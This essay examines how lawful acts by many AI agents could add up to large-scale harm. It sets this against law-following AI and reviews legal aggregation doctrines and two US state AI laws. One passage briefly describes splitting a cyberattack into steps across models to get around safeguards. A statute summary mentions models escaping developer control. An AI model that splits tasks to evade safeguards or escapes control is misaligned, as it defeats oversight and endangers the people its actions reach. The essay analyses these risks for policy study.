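# Lawful acts by AI systems that add up to large-scale harm

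## What the problem is and the terms it needs

Aggregate harm is harm that many acts produce together, although none of them does serious damage alone. For example, exhaust from a million cars makes people in a city ill, even though no single car measurably changes the air. Courts and regulators have difficulty handling such harm because most legal rules concern one act by one actor, such as a driver running a red light or a factory exceeding its permit.

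AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as filing forms, buying goods or trading shares, rather than only writing text. Large numbers of agents could each act lawfully but together swamp a court system, unsettle a market or exhaust a shared resource. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) imagines agents "potentially numbering in the billions" whose rapid small decisions are "individually benign but collectively destructive".

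The possibility bears directly on a proposal called law-following AI. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that developers should build AI agents to be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which weigh legal prohibitions like any other drawback and break them whenever the benefits are greater. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, define law-following AIs as agents designed to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal means when carrying out lawful ones. The term also refers to the policy of requiring such agents in certain settings and to the research field that studies how to build them.

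In their 2025 article, O'Keefe and colleagues care most that AI agents obey central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), rather than every law perfectly. They would let an agent take some legal risk, and they think the case for their proposal is strongest where agents exercise government power. Their working test is that an agent violates the law if a human who took similar actions would probably be violating it. According to the workshop proceedings, law is "not a complete guide to moral behavior" but is preferable to a list of moral values, for reasons that include democratic legitimacy. Both sides therefore accept that lawful acts can cause harm, but they dispute whether many such acts could add up to enough harm to defeat the proposal.

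Stating that dispute requires two more terms. A per-action target is a legal or moral standard for AI behaviour that permits or forbids each action separately. Law-following AI is largely a per-action target, because the agent decides whether to act by working out whether it must refuse an order, or whether the step it is considering carries too much risk of breaking the law. "Do not lie" is a per-action target that doesn't depend on any statute. An instance is one running copy of an AI model. Many instances can share the same weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how a model responds, while working for different people and keeping no record of one another's tasks. Every instance can therefore meet a per-action target on every action without any of them having information about what the actions add up to.

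### Neighbouring problems

Plainly illegal acts raise a different issue. O'Keefe and colleagues describe an imaginary agent that blackmails a teenager out of his cryptocurrency gains. A law-following agent would refuse that job because the blackmail is illegal on its own, regardless of any cumulative harm.

A single lawful act can also do great damage. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI system all the world's financial information and laws and telling it to maximize legal profit. He expects it to find loopholes that no human had noticed. If a single use of one loophole emptied a pension fund, the fault would lie in the rule that permitted it, and legislators could close the loophole.

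Deliberate splitting differs from aggregate harm because one plan lies behind all the pieces. One example is structuring, in which a person breaks a large cash deposit into several small ones, each below the amount a bank must report. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI counterpart, in which someone divides a cyberattack into steps and gives each step to a different model to get around safeguards that would have stopped the whole attack. Investigators who uncover the plan can treat the pieces as a single act.

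Aggregate harm does not require a plan, though the line between it and planned harm is not perfectly sharp. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) mentions "vexatious litigants", people who file large numbers of meritless claims. Each claim is lawful to file, and together the claims overwhelm the court, as in aggregate harm, but one person chose how many to file. The harder and more common case is a total that nobody chose.

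### Four ways in which acts add up

In the simplest case, the harms just add up. If each of n acts does a small harm h, the total is n × h, and halving the number of acts halves the harm. Smoke from household stoves in a town works roughly like this. An AI example would be a thousand agents that each run a factory within its emissions permit, all polluting the same air. GovSim, a 2024 test that Hammond and colleagues describe, includes a small, related simulation in which language models manage industrial pollution.

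Other harms appear only when the total crosses a threshold. Boats can fish a bay for years with little effect on the next year's catch, until too few fish remain to breed and the stock collapses. One more boatload does almost no harm until the threshold is reached, when it destroys the fishery, although the crew that lands it has done exactly what every other crew did. Hammond and colleagues give a financial example with AI assistants that search for better consumer products and switch their users over. Moving one customer's savings to a better-paying account is ordinary good service. If assistants did it for most of a bank's customers at once, they could cause a deposit franchise run, in which a bank loses the cheap deposits that much of its value depends on.

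With congestion, each act takes up capacity that someone else wants at the same moment, as on a motorway at rush hour. Hammond and colleagues give a deliberately low-stakes AI example, in which an assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can choose one later and cancel the rest. One user who does this is a nuisance, but if a few hundred do it on the same Saturday, the town's restaurants are fully booked yet half empty at eight o'clock. Congestion usually passes once demand drops, whereas a collapsed fishery may not recover.

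Acts can also add up by interaction, when one act triggers the next. When someone at a seated concert stands up to see better, the person behind has to stand too, and soon the whole hall is standing with no better view than before. In markets, one algorithm's sale lowers the price, which causes another algorithm to sell. Suppose each sale sets off r further sales on average. If r is below one, one initial sale leads to 1/(1 − r) sales in all, which is two when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. If r reaches one, nothing inside the process stops it. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes while high-frequency trading programs, far simpler than present AI agents, bought and sold at great volume. Hammond and colleagues report that later studies concluded the programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

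Real cases often combine these routes. A bank run involves both a threshold and interaction, since seeing some customers leave persuades others to go. The distinctions are still useful because the routes call for different remedies. Any cut in smoke helps a little, but a cut in fishing that leaves the catch above the limit may only delay the harm. Extra capacity or spreading demand over time relieves congestion, and a pause in trading interrupts a chain of sales.

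### A worked example

A hypothetical public office can handle 1,000 requests a day and opens 250 days a year. It serves 100,000 households, and each files two justified requests a year, for instance a benefit claim and an appeal against a tax assessment. The office therefore receives 200,000 requests a year, or 800 per working day, which leaves a fifth of its capacity unused.

AI assistants then make filing easy, and each household files five requests a year. All five are justified, and the households were already entitled to make them but had not thought it worth an evening of paperwork. The office now receives 500,000 requests a year, or 2,000 every working day, and can handle only half of them, so the queue grows by 1,000 a day. After one year the queue holds 250,000 requests, which is a full year's work. If the office takes requests in order, a household that files on the last day of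 that year waits another year.

Every request was lawful, and each household's share of the damage is negligible. A family that makes five requests instead of two adds three thousandths of one day's work, or about a minute and a half of an eight-hour day. Without those three extra requests, the queue would have held 249,997 requests instead of 250,000.

A smaller increase than the jump to five would also have brought the office to its limit. It runs exactly at capacity at 2.5 requests per household, a rate it would reach if every second household filed one extra request. If filing then fell back to the old rate, the office could clear 200 backlogged cases a day, so a backlog of 250,000 would take 1,250 working days, or five years. If filing stayed at the new rate, doubling the staff would stop the queue from growing but would not shorten it.

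Longer or more complex requests can also overload the office. Schmitz and colleagues define agentic flooding as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains the service. Suppose households still file only twice a year, but AI-written submissions are so long that each takes twice the time to process. The office can then process only 500 submissions a day while 800 arrive, and the backlog after a year is 75,000. Limiting the number of requests per household would do little to reduce it. This invented example shows only that a backlog can grow without anyone doing anything wrong. Schmitz and colleagues have collected 84 possible real cases of flooding, which need to be assessed separately.

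### What changes at machine scale

People overfished bays and overloaded courts long before AI. AI agents change the cost and speed of each act, the number of actors, and how similar those actors are.

Effort comes first because it has limited so much behaviour without a written rule. Schmitz and colleagues use a simple economic model in which people submit a request when they expect the benefit to exceed the trouble of submitting it. That trouble includes learning the rules, completing the forms and putting up with the bureaucracy, and AI agents can reduce all of it. Individuals do not calculate so neatly, but the model often describes whole populations well. For example, reports rose by 33 per cent when Boston introduced an app for requesting city services. Some governments know that paperwork holds demand down, and a few keep it in place on purpose. Their offices rely on a limit that is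 not in any statute, and a cheap AI assistant can remove it.

Speed leaves people less time to notice a problem and step in. A person would need an afternoon to book every restaurant in town by telephone, and would probably give up. In trading, competition pushes firms towards programs that act much faster than their human overseers, so a harmful sequence of actions can finish before anyone understands it.

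Training a leading model is very expensive, but copying it is easy, and Hammond and colleagues observe that developers can spread the training cost over millions of instances. They add that many social processes, from the mundane to the critical, work only because there are limits on how many humans there are and how much each can do. Nobody has a list of those processes, and Hammond and colleagues recommend, among other things, identifying them in advance.

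Similar behaviour across copies may be the least intuitive change. A handful of companies produce the base models on which most agents run, so agents that look unrelated can share the same tendencies, and Kolt therefore expects their actions to be highly correlated. Suppose 10,000 savers each have a one per cent chance of moving their money on a given day. If they decide independently, about 100 will move on a typical day, give or take ten or so, and a bank can plan for that. If they all rely on copies of one model that react identically to the same signal, the average is still 100 a day, but nobody moves on 99 days out of 100 and all 10,000 move on the other. Real agents would fall between these extremes, since users give them different instructions and information. Concentration among developers could also ease. Hammond and colleagues noted in early 2025 that new developers had begun to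 produce competitive models more cheaply.

How much of this is new in kind is debatable. Kolt qualifies his own warning by noting that the law has had to deal for centuries with systemic harm from corporations and governments, which also act on a scale no individual can match. He calls the law's record "mixed".

### The positions in dispute

The aggregation objection is the argument that AI systems which each obey the law can still cause catastrophe together, because compliance with rules about single acts puts no limit on their sum. Six positions respond to it:

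- Existing law already adds acts together in many areas, through rules that treat several acts or several actors as one.
- Regulators should judge each permit by its cumulative impact, meaning the effect of the new activity on top of past, present and foreseeable ones.
- Legislators should cap the total amount of an activity and divide the allowance among those who take part.
- Courts should be able to hold contributors liable for their part in a large harm even when each acted lawfully.
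- The weakness belongs to every per-action target, moral ones included, so an AI system should instead make policy-level choices, picking each action as a rule that all instances in the same situation will follow.
- Law-following AI survives the objection, because a safeguard against illegal acts can be worth having even if it does not prevent every lawful catastrophe.

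## The case that obeying the law does not limit the total

The phrase "individually benign but collectively destructive" comes from a passage in which Kolt asks whether existing law is a good thing to train AI agents to obey. He is not worried there about disobedience. Legislators wrote today's laws for people and for organisations that people run, and he thinks that agents which dutifully comply with those laws may still do a lot of damage to society. He raises this as a possibility and doesn't estimate how likely it is. Written out as premises, the strongest form of the argument is roughly this:

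1. The law tests acts one at a time. In at least some areas where a large total would do great harm, the legality of an act does not depend on how many similar acts other people or agents carry out.
2. Legislators and judges settled those tests when people performed the acts, and human limits on number and speed kept the totals tolerable.
3. AI agents remove those limits, while the legal status of each act stays the same.
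4. Therefore, even if every instance obeys the law every time, its obedience puts no upper bound on the combined effect.

The act-by-act premise is the most important one, because the conclusion follows from it almost directly. Suppose each lawful act does harm h, and society can tolerate a total harm of C. If legality depends only on features of the act itself, another identical act is lawful however many came before it. More than C/h acts will then exceed the tolerable total without any of them breaking the law. The hypothetical public office in the previous section has a limit of 250,000 requests a year, but a household has the same right to appeal its tax bill whether the office has received ten appeals that year or ten million.

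If legislators changed the rule so that an act is lawful only if it keeps the running total at or below C, universal obedience would limit the total. Such a rule would work better with agents that obey perfectly than with people. Whether obedience helps therefore depends on what the rules measure. The premises about human limits explain why the lack of a limit on the total has mattered so little until now.

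The qualifier "in at least some areas" is needed because some laws already add acts together, such as banking rules against structuring. It makes the claim harder to refute, but anyone who relies on the claim has to name an area where no rule limits the total and where the total could become catastrophic.

Legislators can change the rules, so a catastrophe also requires the harm to build up before new rules take effect. Suppose some lawful activity by AI agents is at 2 per cent of the level society can tolerate and doubles every six months. If a new rule takes three years to come into force, the activity doubles six times first and reaches 128 per cent of that level. If it doubled once a year, it would reach only 16 per cent. The objection is much stronger for activities that grow quickly, or whose harm people notice late.

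### Rules fitted to human limits

Law enforcement is one legal practice that depends on human limits. Kolt points out that officials can detect and punish only some violations because their attention and staff are limited, whereas AI agents could find and penalise even the most minor ones. A speed limit that police enforce against one driver in a thousand is in practice a different rule from the same limit enforced against everyone. Kolt fears that complete enforcement would crush civil disobedience and punish people before they can challenge a law in court. Each fine would be lawful, but the government's own AI agents could still cause aggregate harm by issuing so many.

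The concepts that courts use also reflect human limits. Negligence law refers to a "reasonable person", and most crimes require a guilty mind. O'Keefe and colleagues use a working test that compares an agent with a human doing the same thing. This avoids having to fit such concepts to software, but it keeps the assumptions about human limits and applies them to AI agents. For example, an agent that files one benefit claim passes the test because a human who files one does nothing wrong.

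The test can limit how much a single agent does. A human who filed 10,000 claims in an hour might well be abusing the process, and an agent that did the same would then fail. But if 10,000 instances each file one claim for a different family, the test compares them with 10,000 people who each lawfully file one claim, so they all pass.

Respecting the spirit of the law might not limit the total either. Kolt considers agents that take what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view, meaning they treat the law as a standard for their own conduct rather than as a list of penalties to avoid. Such an agent might decline to use a loophole that defeats a law's purpose. Kolt calls building one "a tall order". Even if developers managed it, an instance that helped one family with a justified appeal would be using the right of appeal as intended. To hold back, it would need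 to know about the queue and have a reason to put the queue ahead of its user.

### Harm that nobody can take to court

Courts could in principle act once a total has become harmful, but usually someone has to bring a claim. Smuha (2021) explains in *Beyond the individual* why this often fails in EU law. She sorts harm by whose interest suffers. Individual harm falls on an identifiable person, such as someone a biased facial recognition system treats unfairly because of their skin colour. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across a group. Societal harm goes beyond that sum and damages an interest everyone shares. In her example, people whose faces the system never scans still have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. She also lists election integrity and the rule of law as shared interests.

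Smuha's categories describe who suffers, whereas aggregate harm is defined by how many acts cause it, so a harm can be societal without being aggregate, or the reverse. One official who falsifies a national vote count harms society with a single act, while a million polite e-mails to one person's inbox are an aggregate harm with one victim. Still, she expects a large overlap, because societal harm typically comes from a widespread or repeated practice rather than from one occurrence.

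Claims based on individual rights miss societal harm for several reasons. People often don't know that an AI system has affected them, or can't prove that it caused their loss, which Smuha calls the knowledge gap problem. The loss to any one person may also be too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit, which she calls the threshold problem. The egocentrism problem arises when people consent to a practice because they gain from it, even though it also affects others. For example, when one person consents to data collection, a company can use what it learns to target someone else who never agreed.

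At the public office, a household whose claim waits an extra year knows it has lost something. But it would have to sue 99,999 other households, each of which added about a minute and a half of work and was entitled to file. People also stop trusting the office to decide anything in time, and that wider loss does not belong to any one claimant.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on Smuha here. First, she defines harm as a *wrongful* setback to an interest, and where every act was lawful it is unclear who did wrong. It might be the office, for failing to hire staff, or the legislature. Second, her main examples begin with practices that are already legally doubtful, such as discrimination and disputed consent, so they are better evidence that the wrong people hold the right to sue than that lawful acts alone can do great damage. Individual claims can also sometimes succeed. Smuha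 cites the *Urgenda* climate case of 2019, in which Dutch claimants successfully relied on human rights, but she doubts that this will work generally because courts typically still require proof of individual harm. She would rather borrow from environmental law, which lets members of the public challenge some decisions without such proof.

An analysis from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), Heidi Lund's *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), comes closer to the aggregation objection. Lund argues that EU rules largely fail to address the combined effects of many individually lawful decisions about platform design. In an interview about the analysis, she gives the examples of ranking, recommendation and nudging, which may each comply with every rule but together change what millions of people see and buy. She writes about online platforms rather than AI agents, and she wants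 regulators to make fuller use of existing EU duties on systemic risk rather than write new laws. She also concedes that there is little evidence so far on the size of the effects on trade.

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, screened 1,781 documents and analysed 86. They conclude that large-scale risks from AI rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually. One work they cite suggests that subtle manipulations in political messages could together change an election result without violating anyone's individual rights. However, Uuk and colleagues recorded what academics have written and deliberately did not judge whether it is plausible. They also consulted Smuha's article when choosing their search terms, so their agreement with her is not independent support.

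### From a large total to a catastrophe

A year-long queue is not a catastrophe, but Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how small harms might add up to one. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. In the usual account, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe comes from one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing resources to pursue a goal its designers specified badly. Under her accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions wears down society's ability to recover, until a further shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse.

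A disturbance starts in one place, for example with job losses, and spreads to connected systems, as when unemployment feeds political unrest. Feedback then makes it larger, since unrest can lead to more surveillance, which leads to more resistance. At some point the whole system crosses a threshold and does not return to its earlier state. In the terms of the previous section, this combines interaction with a threshold. Kasirzadeh compares it to climate change, where each emission seems minor but their combined effect may be irreversible.

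Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER", for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. The scenario makes it plausible that a catastrophe could have many causes. It is much weaker evidence that *lawful* acts would be enough, because a good part of it is crime, which a law-following agent would refuse to help with. Thieves steal identities through household devices, networks of hijacked machines attack power grids, and private laboratories engineer pathogens.

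The scenario would be milder without the crimes, but some of the harm would remain. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and an employer can usually replace a worker with software legally. Kasirzadeh does not try to estimate where the thresholds lie, so we cannot use her hypothesis to judge how close such a collapse might be or how many lawful disruptions it would take.

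*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a path to large-scale harm on which every step could be lawful, so it better fits the aggregation objection. In its account, large institutions serve people partly because of explicit control, such as voting, and partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This need gives ordinary people influence even where no law grants it, since a government that mistreats the people who fund and staff it risks losing money and cooperation.

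AI weakens that influence by replacing human labour. Suppose a government raises 100 units of tax, 70 of them from wages. If a tenth of all workers go on strike, it loses up to seven units, and ministers have to listen. If AI systems later do most of the work and only ten units come from wages, the same strike costs the government at most one unit. No company intended this. A firm that replaces 100 workers in a workforce of ten million removes one hundred-thousandth of it, and probably does so because its competitors already have.

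Kulveit and colleagues argue that the losses then reinforce each other, because people with less economic weight have less political influence and so find it harder to get laws that would protect their economic position. They also expect AI to take over more of the production of culture, which could make it harder for people to organise a response. Kolt quotes their warning that the legal system could become "not just complex but incomprehensible to humans". If AI agents draft, interpret and apply most law, people might no longer be able to notice a harmful total and legislate against it. This would undermine the most natural answer to the objection, that legislators can close gaps as they appear.

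The argument relies on much that nobody has yet observed. AI would have to replace most human labour, rather than make workers more productive in their existing jobs. The argument also assumes that explicit controls such as elections and constitutional rights would fail once the economy no longer needed people. In most rich democracies, pensioners do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. But those states still depend on everyone else's work, so pensioners are only a partial counterexample. A slow process leaves people time to react, but it may also never produce the kind of crisis that usually prompts legislators to act.

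Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, make a bolder but narrower claim about civic institutions such as the rule of law, universities and a free press. In their view, these institutions depend on expertise, open decision-making and personal relationships. They argue that AI systems erode expertise, cut decisions short and isolate people from each other, and that these effects come from how the systems are built. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* adds that, in Hartzog and Silbey's account, AI mostly does this damage while working exactly as intended.

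Lawful uses of AI can add up to large-scale harm. A student who asks a chatbot to explain a poem instead of going to see her teacher breaks no rule. Neither does an editor who lets a model choose the day's headlines, or a judge's clerk who accepts a clear summary without reading the file. If enough people do this for long enough, fewer of them learn to judge a poem, a news story or a case. A ban on unlawful acts would not prevent any of these choices.

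Andrew Perlman, in *A Response to "How AI Destroys Institutions"* (2026), calls the argument "provocative" and focuses on one question of method that he thinks would sharpen Hartzog and Silbey's analysis. It is also hard to infer an institution's fate from the design of a technology. To show that AI destroys universities or courts, one has to know how they would have fared without it, and they were already struggling. A review of both articles in Jotwell, a journal where legal scholars recommend recent work, notes that public trust in civil institutions has fallen in polls year after year. That decline began long before generative AI, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI was responsible. People can also use the same tools to support an institution, for instance by finding the one relevant precedent in a large file. Hartzog and Silbey give good reasons to look for a total that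 no rule limits, but "death sentence" is a much stronger prediction than the aggregation objection needs.

### What two state laws count as catastrophic

Two American states have written definitions of large-scale AI harm into law, and both leave out most of what this section has described. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, one of the most powerful general-purpose models, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of property damage or loss, *arising from a single incident*. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack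 or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

The words "single incident" exclude harm that is spread out. If AI agents caused a thousand unconnected losses of two million dollars each, none of them would qualify, even though they would total two billion dollars and a single loss of 1.1 billion dollars would qualify.

Without those words, the definition would still exclude large-scale harm from lawful acts, because the list of forms also rules it out. Suppose thousands of trading agents sell the same shares within fifteen minutes and wipe out billions of dollars. One could reasonably call the crash a single incident, but it would still fall outside the definition, because selling shares is not theft or a cyberattack and each agent did what its user asked. The definition also counts only death, injury and property loss, so it excludes harms such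 as a court system that stops working or voters who lose their influence.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, has a similar effect but different terms. The bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damages. It had no single-incident clause, but it required the harm to come about through a weapon of mass destruction, or through a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime for a human. New York has since amended the act, and Kolt quotes the wording about murder, assault, extortion and theft as common to both states' laws. In either version, the clause on a model's own conduct does not cover a billion dollars of damage from acts that would be legal for a human.

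In California and New York, the definitions mainly determine which dangers the largest developers must assess and report. They don't make aggregate harm lawful, because the rest of state and federal law still applies. Legislators had good reason to keep the list of dangers short, since a developer can test whether a model helps build a weapon far more easily than it can forecast how a billion ordinary errands will affect a court system. But a developer can fully meet the assessment and reporting duties without estimating the combined effect of its model's lawful acts.

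## The case that the law already adds acts together

People who think existing law can cope with aggregate harm reject the premise that the law tests acts one at a time. In several fields, legislators and judges have created aggregation doctrines, which treat several acts or several people as one. For example, American law punishes stalking, although following someone once is usually not an offence.

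These doctrines are exceptions. Porat and Posner (2012), in *Aggregation and Law*, surveyed American private, criminal and public law and found that courts generally refuse to combine claims too weak to succeed separately. In one of their examples, prosecutors accuse someone of interrupting a public official's work on five occasions, never badly enough to commit an offence. The court would acquit on all five charges, even if the series was worse than many single offences. How much the exceptions help with AI agents therefore depends on which acts they combine.

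### Splitting cash deposits

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, an American bank must file a report with the Treasury when a customer pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash. The reports help investigators trace the proceeds of crime. Banks filed about 21.5 million of them in 2025, according to a letter from lawmakers that the law firm Orrick (2026) summarises. The letter also cites government auditors' finding that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4 per cent of such reports. The threshold has never changed. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML reporting cutoffs* (Roland, 2026) describes pressure to increase it, and a bill in Congress, the *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, would set it at $30,000.

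A federal regulation, *Aggregation* in the eCFR (the online edition of US regulations), requires banks to add some cash transactions together. A bank must treat them as one if it knows they are "by or on behalf of any person" and they total more than $10,000 in or out during one business day. If a baker deposits $6,000 in cash in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon, and the bank knows that both deposits are hers, she has made a reportable deposit of $11,000, whatever her motive. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that administers the reports, applies the same test to businesses with a common owner.

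The baker could avoid the regulation by coming back the next day or going to another bank. Congress responded in 1986 by making structuring a crime. Several appeals courts had not regarded it as one until then, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, an archived page of its manual for prosecutors. Under the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, it is a crime to split a transaction, or help split one, in order to evade the report. The definition that the FFIEC, a joint body of US bank regulators, gives to bank examiners covers any amount of cash, at any number of banks, on any number of days, and includes people who act together or on someone else's behalf. The maximum sentence is five years, or ten if the offender breaks another law at the same time or the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than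 $100,000 in a year.

Courts disagreed about how much a depositor had to know to be guilty. In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a debt of $160,000 playing blackjack at a Nevada casino, and a week later he returned with $100,000 in cash. The staff told him that they would have to report a cash payment of more than $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque without a report. When he learned that banks had to report such sums too, he bought cheques for less than $10,000 each from different banks. The trial judge told the jury that Ratzlaf had to know about the banks' duty and intend to evade it, but didn't have to know that splitting was illegal, and the jury convicted him.

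In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), five of the nine justices overturned the conviction. The penalty clause applied only to people who broke the law "willfully", which the majority took to mean that Ratzlaf had to know structuring was a crime. They pointed out that people split transactions for many reasons, such as fear that a report of a large deposit will attract burglars. They also noted that in 1873 the Court had seen nothing illegal in paying a $20 debt with two $10 cheques to save a two-cent stamp duty. The four dissenters answered that splitting tens of thousands of dollars to defeat a reporting duty one knows about is hardly innocuous.

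Congress sided with the dissenters eight months later and removed the word "willfully" for this offence. Prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant meant to evade the report. Williams argues in *The Willful Standard in Bank Criminal Statutes* that the Court's stricter reading may still apply to other financial offences that use the word.

The episode gives some support to people who expect legislators to close gaps as they appear. Congress acted within a year after prosecutors started losing cases. But the ban on splitting came 16 years after the reporting duty, which is a long time if the activity being regulated doubles every six months.

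### Steps in one tax plan

American judges have developed a comparable rule for tax, called the step transaction doctrine. It lets a court tax a series of formally separate steps as the single transaction they amount to. Lawyers usually trace it to *Gregory v. Helvering*, a 1935 Supreme Court case.

Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held 1,000 shares in a second company, Monitor. If her company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she set up a new company, Averill, on 18 September 1928. Three days later her old company moved the Monitor shares into it, and on 24 September she dissolved Averill and took the shares. She claimed that this was a corporate reorganisation, which would have left her owing only the lower tax on a capital gain. The Court agreed that people may arrange their affairs to reduce their tax, but it held that a company which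 existed for six days and did no business was not part of any real reorganisation, even though each step matched the wording of the statute.

Later courts developed three tests for joining steps, and they give different answers on Gregory's facts. Under the binding commitment test, a court joins the steps only if the taxpayer was legally bound to take the later ones when she took the first. Gregory controlled both companies and had apparently promised nobody that she would dissolve Averill, so her steps would probably remain separate. Under the end result test, a court joins steps that the taxpayer intended from the outset as parts of one plan. Gregory set up Averill to get the Monitor shares, so she would lose. Under the mutual interdependence test, a court considers whether the early steps would have been pointless without the later ones. Moving shares into an idle company achieved nothing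 unless the company then passed them on, so she would lose here too, without the court having to decide what she intended.

Courts don't agree on which test applies when, but each test concerns the steps of one plan. If an AI tax assistant carried out a manoeuvre like Gregory's for 100,000 clients, a court could use the doctrine to undo it for each client in turn. But if each client had a genuine business use for the new company, and the arrangement passed all three tests, the state might still lose billions in revenue. That total would give a court no reason to join one client's steps to another's.

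### Several people treated as one

Conspiracy law can add lawful acts together when an agreement connects them. Under the general US federal statute, two or more people commit a crime if they agree to commit an offence, or to defraud the government, and one of them takes a step towards it. The step itself can be lawful, such as hiring a van. But the agreement must have an illegal aim, or involve deceit if the charge is fraud on the government, so a group that openly organised 10,000 honest benefit claims in the same week would be difficult to prosecute for conspiracy.

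Using the same helper doesn't by itself create an agreement among the people who use it either. In *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), a broker named Simon Brown fraudulently obtained federally insured loans for customers, most of whom had no connection with one another. Prosecutors charged them with a single conspiracy. The Supreme Court overturned the convictions because the evidence showed several separate conspiracies, which it compared to the spokes of a wheel without a rim. An AI model that serves a million strangers is in a similar position to Brown, although those strangers, unlike his customers, aren't doing anything wrong.

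The law can treat several investors as one person even if they have no illegal aim. Section 13(d) of the US Securities Exchange Act requires anyone who acquires more than 5 per cent of a class of a public company's voting shares to disclose the holding. If the section applied only to individual holdings, four funds could each buy 2 per cent and build a block of 8 per cent without disclosing it. The section therefore counts people as one person if they act as a "group" in buying, holding or selling the shares. They need not intend to avoid disclosure, and a court can infer from their conduct that they were acting together. However, four funds don't form a group merely because the same AI model recommended the shares to each of them, even though their combined holding is also 8 per cent.

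A British rule on freedom-of-information requests requires the loosest link between the acts it adds together. A public authority can refuse a request that would cost too much to answer. Regulations from 2004 set the limit at £600 for central government and £450 for most other public bodies, and value staff time at £25 an hour, so a council has to spend at most 18 hours on a request. The authority may add together the costs of requests for similar information that it receives within 60 working days if they come from one person, or from people who *appear* to the authority to be acting in concert or as part of a campaign. If six members of a residents' association each send a question that takes four hours to answer, the total is 24 hours and the council can refuse them all.

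Because the test depends on appearances, it could apply to people who have never met. Residents who ask the same chatbot for help may send almost identical letters, and a council could mistake them for a campaign. Media Drum World, in a news digest that relies on law firms' readings of the regulator's guidance, reports that authorities should handle AI-drafted requests in the usual way but may refuse some repeated near-identical requests or organised campaigns. A council that treated similar wording as proof of a campaign would be adding together the acts of strangers, but only because it wrongly assumed they had coordinated.

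### One person's lawful filings

Courts can also restrict a person because of how many cases he has already brought. In California, a judge can declare someone a vexatious litigant if he has brought and lost at least five cases without a lawyer in seven years, not counting small claims. He may then need a judge's permission to file another. In England, the High Court can make a similar order at the Attorney General's request against someone who has "habitually and persistently and without any reasonable ground" brought vexatious proceedings.

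Such an order changes the conditions for the person's next filing without punishing any of the earlier ones. It is closer than any criminal penalty to what the law lacks, according to the aggregation objection, because the person's right to file again depends on how many similar filings came before.

The order is still based on only one person's filings, and mainly the hopeless ones. The households at the hypothetical public office have no record of losing, and an order against any one of them would barely shorten the queue.

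Schmitz and colleagues note that vexatious litigants have so far been rare enough for courts to deal with case by case, because litigation takes effort, and that AI agents could make them much more common. If every order against a vexatious litigant needs its own hearing, a court with thousands of them would have to spend a good deal of time on these orders.

### Comparing the links

Rules against splitting a construction project to escape environmental review follow a similar pattern to the ones above, which vary widely in how they connect the acts:

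| Rule | What counts towards the total | What links the acts | State of mind | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's duty to report cash | Cash paid in, or cash taken out, on one business day | One person makes the transactions or is behind them | The bank must know of the link; the customer's motive is irrelevant | More than $10,000 |
| Structuring offence | Cash transactions at any banks, on any days | A plan to avoid a report | Purpose of evading the report | No minimum for each piece |
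| Step transaction doctrine | Formally separate steps | One tax plan | Varies by test: a legal commitment, an intention from the outset, or neither | None |
| Conspiracy (US federal) | Acts by people who have agreed | An agreement | Intent to achieve an illegal object | Two people and, under the general statute, one step towards the object |
| Section 13(d) group | Shareholdings | Acting together over the company's shares | A common purpose, but not evasion | More than 5 per cent of a class of shares |
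| UK information requests | Cost of answering | One requester, or people who appear to act in concert or in a campaign | The authority need not prove any | £450 or £600, over 60 working days |
| Vexatious-litigant order (California) | Lost cases | One litigant | None under the five-case test | Five cases in seven years |

Several of these rules would work for AI agents even though software has no guilty mind. A bank adds up deposits regardless of motive, and the California test counts lost cases. The greater difficulty is linking the acts, because each rule depends on a common owner, plan, agreement or litigant, or at least on the appearance of coordination.

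### Twelve deposits of $9,000

Twelve cash deposits of $9,000 total $108,000, no matter who makes them. In the first version of this example, all twelve reach the same bank on the same day.

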